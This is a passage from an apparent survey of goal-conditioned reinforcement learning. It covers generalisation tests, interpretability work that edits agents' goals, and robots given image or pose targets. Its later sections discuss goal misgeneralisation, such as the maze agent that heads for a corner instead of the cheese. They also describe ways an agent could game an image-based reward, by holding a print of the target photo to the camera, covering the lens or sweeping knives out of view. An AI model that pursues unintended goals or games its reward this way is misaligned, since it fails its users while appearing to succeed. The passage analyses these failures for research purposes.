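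The agents move boxes on a grid without walls. They can pick up a box and put it down again, so no mistake is permanent. In the test of exact stitching, the board is divided into quarters. Agents are trained to move all the boxes from one quarter to a neighbouring one, then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a bootstrapped DQN was nearly perfect in both training and testing, while two methods without bootstrapping, one of them contrastive, did much worse in testing than in training. As the number of boxes grew, only the DQN kept any real success, and its success rate also fell to 0% with four boxes.

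The failure with four boxes is only partly a failure to join two routes. An agent should first move every box to the neighbouring quarter and then move them all on. Some agents moved one box on too early, leaving the boxes in an arrangement across quarters that had never occurred in training. Those agents then faced an unfamiliar state as well as an unfamiliar pairing.

The test of generalised stitching avoids this complication. In training, some boxes start on their targets, and in testing none do, but every arrangement the agent can pass through is familiar. Agents that had only needed to move two boxes out of three could mostly move all three. This held for both contrastive learning and the bootstrapped methods, although a bootstrapped DQN had the smallest gap between training and testing. The one clear exception was a DQN without bootstrapping, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues think explored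 too little.

Larger critics narrowed the gap further, both with and without bootstrapping, and the researchers conclude that critic size matters more than whether bootstrapping is used. Their evidence comes only from the second test. They didn't try larger critics on the quarters test, where bootstrapping had its clearest advantage.

It is also somewhat surprising that a larger network helps a contrastive critic, because it could fit the training data more exactly, and in the three-walk example an exact fit rates C as unreachable from A. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the network joins the pieces in its internal representation, but they don't test that explanation. Ghugare and colleagues had found no benefit from more layers, but they enlarged an imitation policy that learnt from a fixed dataset. The agents on the box grid collected 500 million steps of their own experience, which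 may have given a larger network more to learn from.

### Longer routes than any in training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a deeper network helps a contrastive agent reach targets farther away than those it trained on. A four-legged robot had to walk round the wall of a U-shaped maze. Training targets were at most 3 units from the start, and the test targets lay on the far side of the wall. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest test target, 4 units from the start. Agents with 16 layers had moderate success, and agents with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest target, about 6 units away.

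Wang and colleagues designed the experiment so that no test pair would occur in training, and the robot was never commanded to make any of the test journeys. But it gathered its own experience, and it could have walked past its target on a practice trip, which would have given the critic examples of longer journeys. Deeper networks explore more widely, so they may have had more such examples.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) gives a theory of when this kind of success is possible. An agent has *horizon generalisation* if acting optimally for all nearby pairs of start and target makes it optimal for all distant pairs too. The theory connects this to *planning invariance*, where the agent takes the same action whether it is given a distant target or a waypoint on the best route there.

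Suppose an agent is optimal for targets up to 3 cells away and is given a target 6 cells away. If the agent is planning invariant, it acts as it would for the waypoint 3 cells ahead, and that action is correct by assumption. After one step the target is 5 cells away, and the same argument applies. The agent is therefore optimal up to 6 cells, and repeating the argument extends this to 12, 24 and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that agents are planning invariant if they choose actions by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

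The proof requires the agent to succeed on short trips *everywhere*. If the agent has never practised in the north corridor, the theorem doesn't guarantee success there, however good the agent is elsewhere. The theorem therefore covers longer routes over familiar ground, but not new regions. The assumption matters because invariance to planning isn't enough. An agent that acts at random is perfectly invariant, since it ignores the command, but it can't reliably reach even the nearest targets.

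Real networks lose some accuracy with every doubling. Myers and colleagues measure this with a number η, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps when the target is twice as far away. In a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for contrastive critics based on an ordinary distance and about 0.8 for one based on a quasimetric. If an agent always succeeds at 10 m, these values imply the following success rates:

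| Distance to target | η = 0.5 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50% | 80% |
| 40 m | 25% | 64% |
| 80 m | 12.5% | 51% |

The paper also defines an agent's "reach" as the sum of its success rates over all distances, which is infinite if η is at least 0.5. An agent with infinite reach can still rarely succeed at long distances. With η = 0.5, it would succeed on only about one attempt in a thousand after ten doublings of the distance, and the sum is infinite only because the distances have no upper limit.

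Myers and colleagues then trained a four-legged robot on targets up to 10 m away and tested it on more distant ones. Several methods generalised to some degree, but none did so perfectly. In a winding maze and with a humanoid robot, the quasimetric critic again kept more of its success than the ordinary one. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that a quasimetric critic learnt more slowly and succeeded less often on their box grid. They suggest that it brought no benefit because every move there can be undone in the same number of steps, so letting distance differ by direction adds needless complication.

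### Not arriving, and arriving somewhere else

Nearly all these tests report how often the agent reaches the commanded target, and an agent can miss in two very different ways. In a *failure of competence*, it doesn't arrive because, for example, it falls over, gets stuck at a wall or walks in circles. In a *failure of aim*, it competently reaches something else. For example, an agent commanded to go to the north end of the maze walks to the east end from wherever it starts, and stays there.

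The difference matters when redirecting an agent, because a robot that stalls does nothing useful, while one with the wrong aim may carry every box to the wrong shelf. Learning to walk better helps an agent that keeps falling over, but if the agent has the wrong aim, it will only reach the wrong place more reliably.

A success rate measures competence and aim together, because an agent needs both to reach its target. In simulations by Jung and colleagues, the success rate for unseen targets was 79%, but we cannot tell from that figure whether competence, aim or both were lacking in the other 21% of attempts. The same is true of the four-legged robot that reached only the nearest target in the U-shaped maze. It may have been heading for the right place and failed to get round the wall, or heading for a place it knew from training.

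Some of the researchers looked at individual attempts, which give a few hints. The agents that carried one box ahead too early were moving it towards the commanded quarter, so this looks like a failure of competence. The pessimistic agent whose paths stayed in the upper half of the circle is harder to classify. Its aim was wrong if it went to the same familiar target whenever the command lay in the lower half, but it lacked competence if it only drifted around the familiar region.

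To distinguish a failure of aim from a failure of competence, an experimenter can record where the agent ends up as well as whether it succeeds. Suppose training targets lie between 0 and 20 cm along a line and the command is 30 cm. If the box ends near 20 cm from many different starting points, and the agent pushes it back there after someone moves it, the agent is aiming at the nearest familiar target. If the final positions are scattered, the problem is more likely competence. Repeating the test with commands of 25 and 35 cm would show whether the agent still responds to the command at all. Dash traced endpoints this way on a small grid, but only for training targets. Researchers usually call failures of aim *goal misgeneralisation*, and look for them by changing the environment so that the intended target and a plausible substitute require different behaviour.

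## Inspection of trained networks: where the goal is stored and whether it can be changed

Suppose an agent is told to go to the north end of a maze but keeps walking to the east end. Its operator can enter a different command or change the numbers inside its network. A new command helps only if commands control where the agent goes. Editing the network can work even if they don't, but someone first has to find out what does.

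Researchers have edited both kinds of numbers in a network, the *weights* and the *activations*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The activations are intermediate results that the network computes from each input.

### Pointing a search at a new target

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed retargeting an AI system by editing it. (Retargeting here means directing the system towards a new goal, and doesn't involve the permutations in Turner and Tadepalli's definition.) The proposal assumes that the system chooses its actions through an internal search that can work towards different targets, and that it has internal concepts close to human ones. With good enough inspection tools, an engineer would locate the search and the concept for the desired target, then connect the two. The goal the system had picked up in training would then no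 longer matter, though someone would still have to choose the right target.

Commenters under the post objected that a practical search relies on heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first, and that these suit one particular goal. The search algorithm A*, for example, first examines the routes with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of eleven cells, and its estimate is the distance to the right-hand end. If an engineer moves the target to the left-hand end but doesn't change the estimate, A* examines all five cells on the right before it tries the left, so it finds the target after examining ten cells instead of five. In a large space, it might run out of time. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose rules for judging who is winning would be useless if the goal were to have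 as many pawns as possible at some point in the game.

Wentworth replied that many heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. For instance, the straight-line distance in a maze, ignoring walls, is a usable estimate for any start and target. A commenter answered that if a system only ever has one goal, training will probably fill it with heuristics for that goal.

Goal-conditioned training weakens this objection, because the agent has many goals. A universal value function V(s, g) is a heuristic that takes the target as an input, and training improves it for many targets at once. The objection still partly applies to targets unlike those in training, where the estimates may be less accurate.

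### Looking for goals in a game-playing agent

*Searching for Goals* tested Wentworth's idea on a small agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent earns rewards for achievements in gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights, and it trained for a billion steps.

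*Linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a network's activations, were good at predicting which goal or subgoal the agent might be pursuing. But probes given only the raw observation were just as good, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next task obvious. The probes therefore gave no evidence that the activations stored a goal beyond what was already on the screen. Adding the patterns that the probes had learnt to the agent's activations also did not make it pursue other goals.

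Editing the weights worked better. The author trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each rewarded for only one thing, such as killing cows or building bridges across water, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to earn as much of the new reward as the retrained copy.

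These numbers are small partly because the method heavily penalised the copies for changing their weights. The transplants also needed a separate training run for each new goal, whereas Wentworth's proposal would redirect a search that already exists. The author concludes that the agent has partly retargetable reflexes, each tied to a specific goal, and no general goal-directed reasoning that someone could direct at an arbitrary target. A transplant may simply strengthen a habit, such as digging up coal whenever coal is nearby.

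### Plans that researchers can read and change

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found much more structure in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four target squares on an 8×8 board. One careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It trained for 250 million steps and had no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

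The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would next step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Unlike in Craftax, the probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the raw board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate over those steps, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

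To test whether these plans guide the agent, the researchers built levels that could be solved by a short or a long route. They added the probes' pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with edits based on untrained, random probes for comparison.

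| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random probe, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 | 27.8 |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The plans therefore influence the agent's moves, but the edits changed only the route, since the boxes still ended up on the target squares. *Searching for Goals* describes giving an agent a different goal in this environment as infeasible.

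### Moving a target inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues changed where an agent went. The agent was a network with 3.5 million weights that took an image of a maze as input and was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. It came from the research behind *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

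The layer halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 grids of 16×16 called *channels*. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the cheese's position. They replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze and looked at the fork where the agent chooses between the cheese and the corner. The agent's most likely move there changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

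The researchers then raised a single activation in one channel, at the point corresponding to a square they chose. The agent often went towards that square and ignored the real cheese. They measured control by the average probability, per step, of the moves leading directly to the chosen square. In 13×13 mazes it was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. An agent with a probability of 0.647 at every step has only a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path without deviating, and at 0.695 the chance is 2.6%. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the top right corner.

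Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of these edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. The edit is arguably also a false input that makes the network act as if there were cheese on the chosen square, so the agent may still be pursuing cheese.

The attraction to the corner was harder to remove. Mini and colleagues found that adding a certain pattern of activations made the agent more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to go there. This is a problem for correcting such an agent, because the corner is the goal that nobody intended.

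### What carries over to commanded goals

None of these three agents received an explicit target state. The Craftax agent earned rewards for achievements, and the other two had to find their targets in the observation. The studies therefore can't show where a goal-conditioned network stores g. The value maps of contrastive critics with 4 and 64 layers come from agents that do receive a target, but they show how well the critic has learned the maze, not how the network stores g.

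The studies show that ordinary reward training can produce internal plans and representations of targets that influence behaviour, although the Craftax agent showed no sign of them. Goal-conditioned agents plausibly have them too, since their reward depends on using the target. The maze study also suggests that changing the input is a better way to redirect an agent than editing its network, provided the network uses that input. Editing would then be useful mainly against a goal that no input specifies, such as reaching the corner.

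In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. They used non-linear probes to recover a coarse map of the grid from the model's activations, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this recovered map.

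The researchers also placed a key in a grid without a door, where it had no use. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This suggests that something other than the command influenced the model's route.

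### When something other than the command decides

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (2023), Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment in which a command could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why they pursued those goals. They tentatively attribute this behavior to *implicit goal conditioning*, in which subtle features of the environment determine the goal much as a command would.

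The maze agent seems to fit this description. Using three distances, Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the walking distance. Seeing the cheese close by therefore seems to help prompt the agent to fetch it, though the three distances leave many of its choices unexplained.

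An agent's training history also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learnt one target, and the other 96 went through a second stage of training, usually with a different target. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

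The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and the scores predicted the more popular object in 89.7% of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Features of the first target remained attractive after the second stage, even when the second target didn't share them. If the two targets did share a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learnt less about the second target's other feature.

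These agents received no goal input, so the experiment is about redirecting an agent by retraining it. The retrained agent may still have some preference for the old target. A goal input avoids this problem if the network follows it.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found that some networks usually don't act on a changed instruction. They tested four robot policies that take camera images and verbal instructions. All four succeeded on at least 98% of attempts at one set of simulated tasks. The researchers then kept each scene the same but named a different object, which was visible and within reach. Depending on the policy, the robot still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the new one in only 0.5% to 13.0%.

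In the two policies that the researchers probed, a linear probe could identify the newly named object almost perfectly. The probe read the part of the network that processes the instruction's words, which makes the result less surprising, but it does show that the network still encoded the command. Jiang and colleagues point out that robot datasets often pair a scene with a single task, so a policy can learn what to do from the scene alone. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the same failure and proposes a remedy that works without changing the original policy's weights. The method predicts one action with the instruction and another without it, then amplifies the difference.

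### Which goals require a model of the world

An agent's responses to commands can also reveal what its network must contain. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent able to handle a wide enough range of goals must have learnt a predictive model of its environment. The theorem concerns only the policy, so it applies to any type of network.

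The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the whole state, and it can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals specify a set of states, or of states and actions, and whether the agent should be in that set now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of up to n simple goals, where n is the *depth*. A goal can also allow the agent to complete any one of several such sequences. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

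Let P be the probability that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for n = 51 and 0.05 for n = 201.

In the proof, the agent in effect faces a series of bets. Suppose a jump over a stream succeeds 70% of the time, and an agent that falls in can climb out and try again. The agent wins if it steps left and then succeeds in at most r of ten jumps, or if it steps right and then succeeds in more than r. A perfect agent steps right when r is 6, which gives it a 65% chance of winning, and left when r is 7, which gives it a 62% chance. Someone who sees only these first steps can work out that the jump's success rate is between about 65% and 74%.

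These goals depend on the agent's history, since its final position doesn't show how many jumps succeeded. Most goal-conditioned agents receive a single target state, which is a goal of depth n = 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing at that depth. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for next-step goals, its policy places no useful limits on P.

Being able to reach any single state eventually isn't enough either. In an environment like this one, an agent that has learnt nothing and acts at random will eventually reach every state with probability 1, so its failure rate is 0.

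A discounted objective does require some knowledge. In the earlier river example, with γ = 0.9 and a persistent goal, the agent should jump only if the jump succeeds more than 81% of the time, so its choice shows whether the probability of success is above or below 81%. An agent with many targets has to make many such comparisons, but the theorem doesn't establish that together they form a full model.

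*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. It also shows that the agent needs to handle only goals that offer a choice between two sequences. Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the guarantee didn't apply to them. The recovered model still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learnt to handle deeper goals.

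The theorem proves that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment but, as Richens and colleagues point out, not that the agent uses this information to plan. The theorem adds little for contrastive agents, whose critics are trained to estimate which states tend to follow each action.

### Having a goal or responding to a command

A goal-conditioned agent might have the commanded goal, or it might only respond to the command. The best argument that it has the goal is that a competent agent takes different routes from different starting points and, if someone moves the box away from its target, pushes it back. The target g explains all of this behaviour, while a list of stimuli and reactions would have to be extremely long to do the same. Colas and colleagues borrow from psychology the idea that a goal is a mental representation that an organism commits to and that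 directly influences its behaviour. The maze and Sokoban agents show that trained networks can contain representations of targets and plans that influence behaviour in this way.

The best argument for the second view is how the agent behaves when its target changes. The program that runs the agent enters the target g again at every step. If it enters a different target partway through, a policy π(a | s, g) chooses actions using only the current state and the new target, and it doesn't return to the old one later. The commitment that Colas and colleagues describe therefore comes from the program repeating the same target, to which the network only responds.

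Both descriptions are accurate, but they apply to different things. The network together with its current command has a goal, in the sense that the target predicts where the agent will end up. The network alone has the ability to reach many targets, along with any preferences that came from training rather than from a command, such as the maze agent's attraction to the corner. The combination has the commanded goal to the extent that changing the command changes the outcome, which goal sensitivity measures. By that standard, a well-trained agent has the commanded goal on familiar targets, but the robot policies that kept reaching for the original object mostly did not.

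## Robots and image targets: when the goal is an observation

In most of the experiments so far, the target was a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of a box, and a simulator supplied the box's true position. A physical robot may have only a camera. Its user can give it a photograph of the desired result. Nobody has to measure coordinates, but the target is now an observation that shows only part of the state.

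### The closed drawer

A target image may not show everything the user wants. Suppose someone puts three knives in a kitchen drawer, closes it and takes a photograph. The next day the knives are on the table, and a robot receives the photograph, which shows a clear table and a closed drawer, as its target. If each knife can be in the drawer, on the floor behind the table or in a cupboard, all out of view, then 27 arrangements match the photograph, but the user wants only the one with all three knives in the drawer.

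Several states can match the same goal image, and the objective may favour a wrong one. Suppose the robot pursues a persistent goal with γ = 0.9, and can match the image either by sweeping the knives onto the floor in three steps or by putting them away in eight. Sweeping scores 0.81 and putting them away scores 0.48. Partial-state targets also leave things out, but there the designer chooses which variables to ignore, whereas what an image leaves out depends on the camera's position.

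A goal image includes details that are irrelevant to the task, such as sunlight or a mug in the background, and an exact match would require those too. Two photographs are almost never identical, so the agent needs a measure of similarity to judge whether it has succeeded.

### From pixels to embeddings

The simplest measure compares the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel. If each image is one row of ten pixels showing a black puck (0) one pixel wide on a white table (1), exactly two pixels differ whenever the puck is off target. The squared error is therefore 2 whether the puck is one pixel away or seven, and the agent gets no credit for moving it closer. If the puck is on target but a dimmer lamp lowers the white pixels to 0.5, the error is 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, which is higher than when the puck is off target in normal light.

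Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, compared learned summaries of the images instead. They trained a *variational autoencoder*, which consists of two networks. The encoder e compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its embedding, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. If o is the current image and g the target image, the reward is

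−‖e(o) − e(g)‖

Training also keeps the embeddings close to a bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw from it usually gives a plausible image. The robot practises on these draws, called *imagined goals*, so nobody has to supply goal images during training. Half of the substitute goals used in relabelling come from the same distribution, and half come from later in the episode.

A physical robot arm learnt to push a puck this way from about 25,000 steps of practice, without demonstrations. Over 15 test attempts, the puck stopped an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for hindsight relabelling with pixel distances. In simulation, an agent trained with two pucks could also handle one puck or none, which would be difficult for an agent whose input is a fixed list of coordinates.

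Nair and colleagues assume in a footnote that the current image is enough to predict what each action will do, which is reasonable for a puck on a bare table but false for the drawer. They suggest adding memory when the image is not enough. A robot that remembered where the knives went could tell the 27 arrangements apart, but a reward based only on comparing the two pictures would still be the same for all of them.

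### Imagined goals that can't happen

*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) points out that the original method treats every state in its data as reachable at any time. If the robot has a red puck, it wastes an attempt when it practices reaching a target image that shows a blue one.

In *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination*, Nguyen, Ton and colleagues (2025) try to use physics to remove impossible targets. Their encoder produces two lists, one for the physical state of the objects and one for appearance, and training penalises physical states that break rules such as conservation of momentum. The method then draws several candidate goals, scores each for physical validity and for reachability from the current state, and picks one with probability proportional to the product of the two scores. For example, if a floating puck scores 0 for validity and two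 equally valid candidates score 0.1 and 0.9 for reachability, the agent never practises on the puck and practises on the more reachable candidate 90% of the time.

| Task | Original method | With physics |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Pushing | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Picking up and placing | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The numbers are final distances to the goal, so lower is better. The behaviour again comes from reinforcement learning, although the encoder can also train on labels for some physical quantities. Oddly, the 2019 method did worse than its predecessor on all three tasks, so the competing methods may not have performed as well as they could.

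Separating physics from appearance could also help with the lamp. If the separation worked and the reward compared only the physical lists, a change in lighting wouldn't count as a miss. The separation wouldn't help with the knives, because no encoder can recover from one image what was hidden from the camera.

### A robot that predicts the pictures in between

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Act2Goal*, train a robot policy around a *world model*, here a network that generates video. This network takes the current view and the target picture and generates the images in between, and a second network turns the first one's internal features into actions. The generated images are closely spaced in time for the near future and sparser further ahead. The robot carries out only the actions for the near future.

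The distant images matter most for long tasks. When the robot wrote unfamiliar words of seven or more letters on a whiteboard, it succeeded 88% of the time with this arrangement and never with a fixed-length plan. For words of up to three letters, it succeeded 93% of the time with this arrangement and 60% with a fixed-length plan.

The table gives success rates in percent on a physical robot before it practiced any of the test tasks. The last column shows the best of three other methods that also receive a goal image.

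| Task | Familiar version | Unfamiliar version | Best other method, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a word | 93 | 90 | 20 |
| Arranging desserts on a plate | 75 | 48 | 5 |
| Inserting an object | 45 | 30 | 0 |

The robot had trained on inserting a metal part into a hole, and the unfamiliar insertion task required it to put a drink bottle in a cup holder. Practice raised its success rate from 30% to 90%. After each short burst of actions, the algorithm relabels the resulting image as the target and trains the policy to repeat those actions, updating only a small set of added weights. In simulation, training on failed attempts alone still helped, though using all attempts worked best.

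The initial policy imitates demonstrations, and the practice stage imitates the robot's own relabelled actions without a reward or a value function, as in goal-conditioned supervised learning. Neither stage is reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The robot had already practised the task by the time it reached 90%, so that figure does not measure performance on an unseen task.

The results in simulation were less uniform. Average success over four tasks fell from about 65% in familiar scenes to 21% in difficult unfamiliar ones. When the task was moving a can in a difficult unfamiliar scene, a competing method scored 42% and this one scored 13%. Each simulated target picture came from a successful run in the same scene, so the lighting and background matched and the target was certainly reachable. A user at home would first have to produce the desired result by hand, or find a picture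 that is close enough.

### When the agent supplies its own target picture

In *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for a goal image by training a network to predict the final observation of a successful demonstration from the current observation. A goal-conditioned policy then uses that prediction as its goal, g.

The method also picks training targets to suit the agent's ability. It counts how often the agent has come close to each moment of a demonstration, finds the latest moment with enough visits (for example, 100), and draws a target from the moments around it. If that moment is the 80th of 200, a window of 10% on either side gives targets between the 60th and the 100th. After reaching its target, the agent explores further with a policy that imitates the demonstrations.

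Imitation supplies the exploration and the predicted goal, while the goal-reaching policy learns by reinforcement inside a world model. Its reward is the negative of the estimated number of steps to the goal. With 10 demonstrations per task, the method had a higher final success rate than every method it was compared with on five very hard simulated manipulation tasks, tested from starting positions it hadn't trained on. A version that received small camera images did about as well as one that received coordinates.

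This makes the agent easier to use but harder to redirect, because the predictor now sets the target based on the scene, and a user who wants a different result has to override it. The predictor also learns by minimising squared error, which favours averages. If half of the demonstrations move a cup 10 cm to the left and half move it 10 cm to the right, from the same start, the best prediction of its position is the middle, where no demonstrator put it. If the predictor outputs an image instead, the best prediction shows two faint cups.

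### Poses as targets for humanoids

A target can also describe the robot's own body. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained a simulated humanoid with a forward-backward method, which converts a target pose into an embedding that the policy takes as input. They tested it on 50 stable poses without training it specifically for any of them. It succeeded 48% of the time on average, and a version with about eleven times as many weights succeeded 66% of the time. Agents trained separately for each pose succeeded 98% of the time.

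The failures are concentrated in certain poses. The table shows how close the smaller version stayed to its target over an episode, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Target pose | One network for all poses | Network trained for this pose |
|---|---|---|
| Arms stretched out sideways | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Kneeling | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Push-up | 0.11 | 0.97 |
| Handstand | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| High side kick | 0.03 | 0.98 |
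| Crunch | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The simulated body can do all of these, so the limit is what the shared network learnt. Its training combined reinforcement learning with a reward for resembling about 29 hours of recorded human movement, and Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it struggles with tasks far from those recordings. Because of this reward, two routes to the same pose can score differently, so the objective isn't purely to reach the target pose. Human judges found its movements more natural than those of the specialised agents for 69% of the poses.

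An attempt counts as a success here if the agent is at the pose at any moment. A planner with access to the simulator succeeded 73% of the time, more often than the smaller network, but its average closeness was 0.47, compared with 0.68 for the network. The planner often reached a pose and then lost it, probably because it planned for positions and ignored velocities.

*BFM-Zero* applies much the same mixture of reinforcement and imitation to a physical humanoid, the Unitree G1. Given a series of poses, the robot settled into each one or, if the pose was impossible, into something similar. The researchers show this in pictures but give no success rate. With a 4 kg load on its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. After the researchers searched for a better embedding, without changing the network's weights, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

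*METATRON* (Tessler, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy that accepts partial poses as goals, such as where one wrist should be at a given time. Expert policies first learn to follow recorded movements through reinforcement learning, and the final policy imitates the experts. In simulation, it reached 83% of 54 wrist targets without falling, while the better of two systems that first plan a full movement reached 39%. On a physical G1 robot, a short program made the robot sit down on a sofa by giving it targets for its torso and feet. Because partial targets leave the rest of the movement open, the results can be surprising. For example, a sudden command to travel at 2 metres per second from a standstill often produced a front roll.

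A robot can be less accurate when its goal specifies more at once. In *HIPC* (2026), a humanoid missed a commanded body position by 8 cm on average when that position was the whole goal, and by 13 cm when the goal specified its full state. In *AnyBody* (2026), a physical G1 robot follows a target for its right wrist around a table and into a deep squat.

### What a new picture can change

Redirecting these robots is easy when the new target resembles those they trained on. A new photograph can change the word on the whiteboard, and a new pose can make the humanoid kneel. Unfamiliar tasks may need practice, as with the bottle, or a search for a better prompt, as with the load, and handstands need more training. Jung and colleagues' policy, which describes a new target as a familiar one plus a difference, might extend the range of targets these robots can reach, but only where the differences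 follow a regular pattern.

Some wishes don't fit in a single picture, however well the robot is trained.

| Wish | Why one picture isn't enough | What could be added |
|---|---|---|
| Put the knives in the drawer and close it | The contents are out of sight | An earlier picture of the open drawer |
| Put the cup on any shelf | A picture shows one shelf | A set of acceptable pictures |
| Carry the soup without tilting it | Spilling on the way may leave no visible trace | A limit on the tilt at every step |
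| Keep stirring | No final arrangement is the aim | A target movement |
| Tighten the screw | A loose screw can look tight | A force measurement |

An earlier goal image of the knives in the open drawer helps, but it doesn't guarantee that they will still be there when the drawer is closed. The robot could put the knives in, match the first image, take them out again and close the drawer. A preference for speed makes this unlikely, because the detour takes longer.

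### State, observation or encoding

An image target is formally a goal over states if the state includes the camera, the lamps and everything else that affects the picture. The achieved goal is then m(s) = e(o(s)), where o(s) is the image the camera takes in state s and e maps an image to its embedding. The objective therefore treats two states as equal whenever their images have the same embedding.

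This answer is correct but can mislead, because the user usually has other states in mind. For example, moving a knife from the drawer to the floor changes the state but not the image, so the reward stays the same. Dimming the lamp changes the image and may change the embedding, so the reward may fall although nothing the user cares about has changed. Removing a crumb too small for the encoder to register changes the state and the image but not the reward. It is therefore most accurate to say that agents like those of Nair and colleagues have goals over their own encodings.

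That encoding can also change, because Nair and colleagues keep training the encoder while the policy learns. A state that counts as close to a given picture early in training may count as less close later. The box-pushing arm did not have this problem because its target was a coordinate with a fixed tolerance. Act2Goal has no reward that compares images. It is trained to reproduce actions, with the picture as an input that helps predict them.

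### Satisfying the camera

If the reward depends only on the camera image, an agent can earn it by changing the view instead of the room. Suppose a print of the target photograph lies within the robot's reach. Holding the print in front of the lens takes two steps and scores 0.9, compared with 0.48 for putting the knives away. Any view with nearly the same embedding as the target would work, even if it wouldn't fool a person, and turning the camera or blocking part of its view might be enough.

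The objective rewards this trick, but a trained agent won't necessarily learn it. The robot must be physically able to affect the view, it must discover the trick during training, and the trick must yield more reward than the intended solution. Nair and colleagues' arm moved only in a plane parallel to the table, so it had little opportunity to use the trick.

The pushing experiment is evidence that the arm did the real task, because the puck's position was measured by hand. An agent that had only made the camera image look right would have left the puck far from its target. The learning curve for the same robot shows only distances between embeddings, so it couldn't have revealed the difference. The agent that pressed a box into the simulated table is a related case, but there the box was on target and only the method was wrong.

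Imitation weakens the incentive to exploit a reward, but it doesn't remove every risk. Act2Goal's practice stage has no reward, yet if the arm happens to cover the camera lens, relabelling stores the dark image as a target the robot has reached. The policy then learns to produce a dark image, which matters if a user ever supplies a dark photograph as the goal.

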